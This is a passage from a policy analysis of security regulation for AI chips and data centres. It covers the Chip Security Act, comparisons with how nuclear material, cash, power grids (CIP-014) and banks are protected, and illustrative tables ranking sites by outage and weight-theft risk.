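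Later drafts gave companies more time and more choice. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and replaced "outfitted with" by "secured by", which seems to allow measures outside the chip itself. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the bill would accept inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. These differ greatly in strength, since a company that diverts chips will presumably also sign a false statement. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected diversion.

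The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people who spoke to Eastland, that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

Chip companies first argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The November announcement greatly weakens the objection to basic location checks, but it doesn't show that the checks would withstand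 a smuggler with a state's help.

Nvidia also objected on security grounds. In August 2025, its chief security officer argued that chips should have no "backdoors" or "kill switches", because hackers and hostile states would find and use them. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, but a location check doesn't need one, since a chip can respond to a timed message without letting anyone read its data or stop its work. Nvidia's supporters can still point out that the bill, as introduced, directed officials to study additional security mechanisms and allowed them to require some later.

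China raised a similar fear from the buyer's side. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing has an obvious interest in opposing a measure against smuggling to China, but other governments may share the worry, since location data could show an American company where their ministries run AI. Publishing the software's code would partly address this worry, because buyers could check what it sends, but they would still have to trust Nvidia with the data. An inspection by an agreed third party would reveal less but cost more.

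Legitimate buyers worry about delay. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that buyers who had already passed background checks faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November export rules. But he would gladly adopt Nvidia's software if it helped his customers get approval. A location check could save legitimate buyers time if officials accepted it in place of some paperwork.

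Politics may have helped the bill more than technical arguments did. Press reports in November linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy, and sponsors of the chip bills cited the scandal in their appeals. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

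### How states protect nuclear material and cash on the road

States regulate other valuable loads much more closely. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material sorts international shipments by the type and quantity of material. Two kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing five kilograms of uranium-235, puts a shipment in the top category. Escorts must then watch it constantly and stay in close contact with forces that can respond to an attack. Even for smaller quantities, the sender, carrier and recipient must agree beforehand on when, where and how responsibility passes between them. That agreement addresses the weakness that thieves exploited in Reno, where nobody was there to receive the trailer when it arrived.

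Private companies transport most cash, but governments often regulate who may carry it. Britain licenses the individual guards. EU rules on moving euro cash by road between countries require a licence, and allow some carriers to use boxes that stain the notes if forced open.

| | Nuclear material (top category) | Cash | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines protection | Type and quantity | Transport rules and insurers | Contracts and insurers |
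| Who may carry it | Carriers the state approves | Often licensed companies or guards | Almost any registered carrier |
| Escort | Compulsory | Usually the vehicle's own crew | Only if the owner pays |
| What a thief gains | Possible material for a weapon | Money, unless the notes are stained | Hardware worth more abroad than at home |

The nuclear model would be hard to apply to chips because there are so many of them. A 300-megawatt campus with 150,000 chips would need 18,750 eight-chip servers. At 26 servers per trailer, they would fill about 720 trucks for one site, or two a day for a year. A police force could not reasonably send an armed convoy with each one.

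The cash model fits better. A government could license carriers for loads above a certain value or number of chips, check their drivers, and forbid them to leave a trailer unattended or pass it to an unlicensed subcontractor. A value threshold is simple, but computing power would be a better measure if the aim is to keep chips from restricted users. A trailer of 26 H100 servers carries 208 chips, so four trailers would exceed the roughly 750 chips at which the November export rule requires a licence for remote access. Large carriers could probably meet such rules easily, but small ones might quit the business, raising prices and leaving fewer lorries for urgent deliveries.

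A chip that does not run outside its licensed location would be the closest equivalent to a stained banknote. It would deter both theft and diversion, because neither a thief in California nor a smuggler in Malaysia could sell a chip that worked for the buyer. But it would require the kind of remote control that Nvidia and China object to, and an attacker who gained control of it could shut down a data centre without a physical attack.

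## How AI sites differ from power plants and banks

Governments have spent decades developing systems to rank and protect power grids and banks, and people who want AI sites designated often point to these systems. The American Security Project, for example, complains that the electricity industry has an official rating of its insider threat, while AI data centres in the same regions have none. How much AI sites could borrow from these systems depends on how the systems work and what they were built to prevent.

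### From Metcalf to CIP-014

On 16 April 2013, attackers cut the phone lines to the Metcalf substation, south of San Jose, California, then shot out 17 large transformers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Power substation attack exposes potential flaws in U.S. infrastructure security* (2014). Grid operators prevented a major blackout by rerouting power and asking the public to use less. Investigators have never publicly named a culprit.

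The attack alarmed officials because it took so little to disable a 500-kilovolt substation. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* reports that the reliability rules of the time did not specifically require owners to guard against physical attack. In March 2014, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered a standard requiring them to do so. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, drafts such standards, the industry votes on them, and FERC decides whether to approve them. NERC delivered its draft in 77 days. FERC approved it that November in *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), and owners had to finish the last steps by November 2016.

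The standard, CIP-014, makes each owner of transmission lines go through these steps:

1. The owner lists its large substations. Any substation at 500 kilovolts or more goes on the list. One between 200 and 499 kilovolts goes on if it connects to at least three others and its lines score more than 3,000 points. A line below 300 kilovolts scores 700 and a larger one 1,300, so a substation with four 230-kilovolt lines (2,800 points) stays off the list and one with five (3,500) goes on.
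2. Engineers simulate the loss of each listed substation. It is critical if its loss could make the grid unstable, split it into separate parts, or set off a chain of failures.
3. An outside organisation checks the finding. If it disagrees, the owner must change the list or record its technical reasons for refusing.
4. The owner works out how someone might attack each critical substation and writes a plan to protect it. Outside security specialists review both.
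5. The owner repeats the assessment every 30 months if it has a critical substation, or every 60 months if it has none.

An owner could save money by finding that none of its substations is critical. NERC therefore audits companies that classify an unusually high or low share of their substations as critical. By February 2018, it had audited about 45 per cent of the owners with critical substations and found no serious violations, though the details are confidential. Utilities must also report physical attacks to an information centre that NERC runs separately from its enforcement staff, so that a company can ask for help without reporting itself to the people who could fine it.

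CIP-014 protects the grid as a whole, so it may not cover an attack that causes only a local blackout. In 2016, a rifle attack on a substation in Utah cut off power to 13,000 customers for up to eight hours, but the standard didn't apply because the substation's voltage, 69 kilovolts, was far too low. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 42,000 customers without power during a cold spell. FERC then asked NERC whether every transmission substation should have a minimum level of protection. According to *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, NERC said no, arguing that a fixed minimum would not stop a more sophisticated or coordinated attack.

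NERC found that owners were carrying out the simulations inconsistently. On 10 September 2026, FERC approved a stricter version, CIP-014-4, which will apply from October 2028, almost six years after the Moore County attack. Owners will have to document their method, simulate how the grid behaves in the moments after an attack, and consider whether attackers could also hit a neighbouring substation. FERC (2026) says the new version also tightens the timetable. An earlier draft, NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), put every owner on a 36-month cycle and included substations due to open within that time. The requirements for protection plans are largely unchanged, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator.

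CIP-014 has been slow to change, but its fixed cycle has still worked better than the US sector plans, some of which are more than a decade old. Owners must repeat their assessments on that cycle even if the federal government doesn't ask them to.

### The design basis threat for nuclear plants

CIP-014 lets each owner judge what kind of attack to expect. For nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a design basis threat that the operator must be able to defeat. The public version covers cyber attacks as well as well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may have an accomplice inside the plant, and can bring automatic weapons, explosives and vehicle bombs. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret.

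The commission tests the defences with mock attacks. In 2005 Congress required it to hold one at each plant at least every three years. A plan that seems sound can fail if, for example, a guard needs 90 seconds to reach a position that the attackers reach in 60.

The nuclear rules have two design basis threats, one for sabotage that could release radiation and one for theft of material that could be used in a bomb. Power reactors must defend against the first, and the few sites that hold enough bomb-usable material must defend against the second. This division would suit AI well, because a site that serves a model to hospitals faces different threats from a site that trains an unreleased model.

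The nuclear model has a large gap, however. American regulations do not require a plant's owner to build in protection against attack by an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government; that defence is the state's job. The top security level for model weights is meant to protect against that kind of attacker, so an AI company that copied the nuclear rule could leave out the threat it most needs to consider.

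Theft is also easier to discover at a nuclear site than at an AI site. If two kilograms of plutonium go missing, the inventory no longer adds up, but if someone copies a company's model weights, the company still has every file it had before.

### How regulators score the largest banks

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list of global systemically important banks each November. The scoring covers five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial companies, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. A bank that accounts for 1 per cent of a category's total across the large banks in the sample scores 100 points in that category. Banks with an average score of 130 or more across the five categories go on the list.

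This invented bank is fairly small but handles a lot of payments:

| Category | Bank's share of the total | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1% | 100 |
| Links with other financial companies | 2% | 200 |
| Difficulty of replacement | 8% | 500 (the maximum) |
| Complexity | 0.5% | 50 |
| Business across borders | 1% | 100 |
| Average | | 190 |

At 190 points, the bank needs extra capital worth 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Without the 500-point cap on the replacement category, it would score 250 and need 1.5 per cent. The cap therefore makes the score less sensitive to the difficulty of replacing the bank's services, which is what would hurt the public most if its systems stopped.

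Extra capital helps a bank survive bad loans, but it can't restart a computer. The method for scoring banks would still be useful for AI because its scores are relative. If officials ranked training sites by their share of the world's AI computing power, a 300-megawatt campus would fall down the list as rivals built gigawatt sites, and they would not have to rewrite a threshold in megawatts.

### Critical technology suppliers to finance

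Regulators have a separate set of rules for the computers that banks depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three European financial regulators supervise important technology suppliers directly. The regulators worry about an outage at a supplier that many banks share, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Each financial company keeps a register of its technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how regulators collected these registers to find out which companies depended on which suppliers. They then judged each supplier by how its failure would affect financial services, how important its customers were, how much those customers relied on it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. The registers, like Australia's rule that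 critical customers must notify their data centres, reveal dependencies that a colocation operator may not know about.

On 18 November 2025, the regulators named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. PwC Legal's list also includes the data centre companies Equinix and InterXion. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that network companies and makers of specialist financial technology were named too. None of the 19 was mainly a developer of frontier models, and Nvidia was not named.

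A designated supplier must name a legal entity as the regulators' point of contact, pay yearly fees and accept examinations by joint teams, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. If it refuses to provide information or admit inspectors, the regulators can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover a day for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is about €2.7 million a day.

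The regulators can only recommend security improvements, though. If a supplier ignores their recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. The harder it is for banks to leave a supplier such as Amazon, the more critical that supplier is and the weaker this threat becomes.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", whose rules took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury designates a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then report serious incidents, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and assess itself every year. When the Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in finance in January 2026, the Treasury had still not designated any suppliers, whereas the EU had produced its first list in ten months. The committee urged the Treasury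 to act.

An AI developer could come under either regime if enough banks relied on its models for important work. A campus used only to train models would have no contracts with banks to list in a register, so neither regime could cover it.

### Nine differences

The table compares a gas power plant and a bank that handles many payments with two kinds of AI site. The inference site runs finished models for many customers, and the campus only trains new ones.

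| | Gas power plant | Payments bank | Busy inference site | Training campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon an outage hurts the public | Minutes, if reserves are short | Hours | Minutes to days, depending on the users | Months, if ever |
| Can the work pause and resume? | No | Partly, since payments can queue | Partly | Yes, from a checkpoint |
| Substitutes | Other plants on the grid | Few at short notice | Other sites with spare chips | Very few |
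| Can a thief take the valuable part? | Hardly | Customer data and some money | Yes, the weights | Yes, the weights and training methods |
| Which is worse, theft or outage? | Outage | Usually outage | Depends on the model and its users | Theft |
| Useful life | Decades | Decades for core systems | A few years | A few years for chips, often less for a model |
| Owners in the United States | Thousands | Thousands, but a few dominate | Dozens | A handful at the frontier |
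| Where the beneficiaries are | Mostly the same region | Mostly the same country | Almost anywhere | Almost anywhere |
| Dependence on the grid | Supplies it | Low, with generators | High | Very high |

A lack of substitutes makes a site critical only if somebody needs its service before the owner can restore it. Hospitals need electricity continuously, and a power station cannot make up for an outage by supplying more later. An AI training campus has very few substitutes, which would normally put it near the top of a list of critical infrastructure, but a developer that loses a week of training can usually carry on from its last checkpoint.

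AI chips and models can lose their value quickly, which is a problem for regulators used to power stations. If chips lose a fifth of their value each year, a cluster loses about half its value over the 36-month cycle in NERC's draft (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51). A model can lose its value to a thief even faster if a rival publishes something similar. Risk can also rise quickly, since FAI expects the threat to a training site to grow with the capability of its models. Yearly scoring, as used for banks, would therefore suit these sites better than the grid's slower cycle. NERC's rule that owners must account for substations due to open soon would also be worth copying, because a campus may be built and start its first training run between two reviews.

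AI sites have few owners, which makes it easier to bring them all together but harder to arrange outside checks. A transmission company can ask another grid planner to review its simulations, since grid companies in different regions rarely have secrets that would ruin them if the reviewer's employer learned them. But many of the people who understand the security of a frontier cluster work for its owner's competitors.

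A power plant's customers mostly live in the region that hosts it, so they benefit from its security, and they usually pay for that security through their bills. People near an AI training campus put up with its demand for power and water, and their police have to respond if someone attacks it. But the model's users, and the people a thief could use it to harm, may live on other continents. A local authority therefore has good reason to protect the site less than the rest of the world would like.

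AI sites also need far more electricity than other computing sites. Suppose a payments data centre uses 3 megawatts and its generators burn 0.27 litres of diesel for each kilowatt-hour. Running for a week without the grid would take about 136,000 litres, or five tanker lorries carrying 30,000 litres each. A 300-megawatt AI campus would need about 450 lorries. Few operators would try to keep a training run going this way when they could save a checkpoint and wait. AI sites also depend on water for cooling, and the American Security Project says a large data centre can use up to 5 million gallons a day.

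An AI site depends on the local power network but could also disrupt it, which a bank's computers are too small to do. According to the same think tank, an attacker who gained control of a site's software could move work around to make its power demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, and this could spread failures across the network.

### Why inference sites are closer to utilities

Once a training campus starts selling access to its models, its customers notice an outage immediately. The harm depends on what they use the models for. The American Security Project reports that 60 per cent of American critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI, but that figure does not show how many could not manage without it. A water company can wait a day for a chatbot that drafts letters, but may not be able to wait that long for a model that controls its pumps.

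Inference is easier than training to spread across sites, so operators can protect it with spare capacity, as utilities do. If five equal sites each run at 80 per cent of capacity and one fails, the other four can take over its work by running at 100 per cent. But the American Security Project says demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so companies have a strong incentive to sell the spare 20 per cent. A regulator might have to require them to hold it in reserve, as grid operators do with generators.

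But each of the five sites would hold a copy of the weights. So officials who applied only utility rules to a busy inference site would make it more reliable, but might also make theft more likely.

### Scoring three sites twice

A scoring exercise shows how much the ranking of sites depends on which harm officials consider. It compares a 300-megawatt training campus with no outside users, a 600-megawatt gas power plant on a large grid, and a bank that handles a fifth of a country's payments. The scores are illustrative and run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and the total is the three scores multiplied.

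The first table assumes that each site stops working for a week:

| Site | How soon harm starts | How many people it reaches | How hard the service is to replace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments bank | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Gas power plant | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Training campus | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The bank comes first because its failure would leave wages and bills unpaid, and its customers could not all move to other banks within a week. The gas plant's failure could cause trouble within minutes, but a large grid has other plants to draw on.

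The second table assumes that someone copies the most valuable information at each site and nobody notices for a year:

| Site and what the thief copies | How useful it is to the thief | How many people could suffer | How hard the harm is to undo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus: weights of an unreleased model | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| Payments bank: customer records | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
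| Gas power plant: plans and passwords for its controls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The campus goes from last to first, and the gas plant drops to last. The bank can give customers new account numbers and the plant can change its passwords, but the campus cannot make the thief's copy stop working. (If the thief used the plant's passwords to shut it down, that harm would belong in the first table.)

The order in both tables is the same whether the scores are added or multiplied, but the reversal does depend on the details of each site. If the gas plant were the only one on an island, it could score 5 in every column of the first table, and its total of 125 would overtake the bank's. If a free model as good as the stolen one came out, the weights would be worth little to the thief. The campus would then score 1 in that column, which would cut its total to 20, below the bank's. If the campus began running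 models for hospitals, its outage scores might change from 1, 1 and 5 to 4, 3 and 3, raising its total to 36, above the gas plant's. Harm would start sooner and reach more people, but other sites could take over some of the work.

A government that kept only one ranking would have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of an outage, and the ranking would not show which risk put a site on the list. This matters because the two risks call for different protections. A second data centre would help a bank that ranks high for outages but would not protect a training campus from theft.

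### Are the existing utility rules enough?

There is a good case against special rules for AI sites. Their greatest physical dependency is electricity, and CIP-014 already protects the substations that matter most to the grid. The EU already supervises the big cloud companies on behalf of banks. NERC is also about to regulate large data centres directly, with audits and penalties. New regimes are slow to set up, and operators already complain about reporting the same incident twice.

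On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for "computational loads", which include AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines, by 31 December, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads* (2026). On 21 October, NERC asked FERC to approve two new categories of regulated company, the owners and the operators of such loads (Troutman Energy Report, 2026).

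These rules are meant to protect the grid from data centres. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States led data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, and the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said such sites can "change their demand almost instantly". The new standards should make their response to faults more predictable, but they don't require operators to control who enters the data hall.

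CIP-014 offers the campus little protection either. If two 230-kilovolt lines feed the campus's substation, the substation scores 1,400 points, less than half what it needs to get on the list. With more lines it might qualify, but engineers would then assess whether its loss could destabilise the grid. The campus draws 300 megawatts, a fifth of the load that the eastern grid lost in 2024 and recovered from. A 5-gigawatt campus might well count as critical under this test, but only because of its effect on other electricity users.

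The argument fails for theft. NERC's authority comes from a section of the Federal Power Act on the reliable operation of the grid. Copying a model does not change a site's demand for electricity enough to affect the grid, so NERC would struggle to justify a rule against it. The EU's rules for bank suppliers come closer because they cover data security as well as outages, but they apply only to companies that banks use.

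Existing rules could be nearly enough to deal with outages at a busy inference site. A grid regulator would oversee its power supply and, if banks or hospitals relied on the site, other regulators would have reason to ask about its backups. The gaps are larger in the United States, which has no general security duty for data centres. The American Security Project notes that operators rarely report physical intrusions because no rule requires them to.

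The procedures in the older rules may be more useful for AI sites than the rules themselves. A training site's owner could identify its critical buildings, have an outsider check the selection, plan against a defined attacker and repeat the exercise every year. The main obstacle would be cost. A regulated utility can usually recover the cost of approved security work from customers who have no other supplier, but an AI developer's customers can leave for a cheaper rival. A government that adapted CIP-014 for training sites would therefore need to bind every developer at the same time or pay part of the cost.
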